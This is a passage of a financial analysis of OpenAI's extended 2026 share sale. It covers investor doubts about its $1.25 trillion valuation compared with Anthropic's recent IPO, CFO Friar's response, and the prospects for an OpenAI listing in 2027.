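On 1 December the FT reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. Faisal's account includes no new deadline, and it is unclear whether the extension was for institutions, wealthy individuals or both. OpenAI had always planned to sell to individuals after the first close, so some delay past 30 October was part of the plan. The FT's total was no higher than the amount investors had wired 25 days earlier, which is a stronger sign of trouble than the extension.

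The extension also undid much of the purpose of setting a deadline before Anthropic's listing, because an investor who had ignored the original deadline could now watch Anthropic trade for two weeks and then buy OpenAI shares at the October price.

According to Faisal, investors objected to OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation and its need for cash. OpenAI's known spending commitments in July were more than $665 billion. Ortutay reported that Anthropic had signed leases and other deals requiring about $900 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months, so the size of OpenAI's commitments can't be the whole objection. Anthropic came much closer to covering its running costs from sales, and its IPO had just raised enough to pay for the next year's commitments.

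One investor in both companies told the FT that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI", Landymore reported. The remark is more credible from an OpenAI shareholder, who has little to gain from talking the shares down, than from someone who backs only a rival, though this investor may own much more of Anthropic or may have wanted to buy more of OpenAI at a lower price. Another investor complained that the "air has come out of the bubble". Landymore noted that AI stocks had been falling more broadly, over worries about spending and about tougher regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

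### OpenAI's answer and the listing date

OpenAI responded to the FT mainly by citing its third-quarter growth figures. Three days later, the WSJ reported a flat autumn, which made those figures look out of date as an argument for the price.

At a recent AI event in San Francisco, Friar also denied that OpenAI was the "biggest loser" from Anthropic's IPO and said it still welcomed suitable investors, according to 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026), a Chinese financial news item of 4 December. Friar said investors asked most about trust and how OpenAI would make money. Friar was optimistic about advertising and about earning revenue from ChatGPT's many free users. On trust, Friar said OpenAI would hold back a model that was too powerful and not ready. The invitation to investors suggests that the round was still open, but 中财网 gave no new total.

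The FT reported that OpenAI now planned to list in the first half of 2027. Faisal presented this as a postponement, but in September Altman had already ruled out listing in 2026, so only the narrower date was new. 中财网 wrote that OpenAI had no plans to list for now, without attributing this to Friar. It may only have meant that OpenAI had not fixed a date.

A listing in that window would come two to eight months after the first close. Pejic expects it to go badly and describes OpenAI as caught in "a down-round trap". Pejic argues that Anthropic earns more and loses far less, so public investors would buy OpenAI only at a heavy discount, probably well below $1.25 trillion. A low price would bring in little cash and damage the company's reputation as a leader in AI.

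The first half of that argument is reasonable, although Pejic made it three days after Anthropic's shares passed $110, when the comparison was more favorable to OpenAI than at the IPO. The claim about cash is weaker. Anthropic's offering covered about 5.4% of its shares. If OpenAI sold the same percentage, even at a valuation of $1 trillion, it would raise $54 billion, almost five times what investors had wired on 6 November. Those who invested at a $1.25 trillion valuation would lose about a fifth of their money on paper, but those who bought in March would still have a gain.
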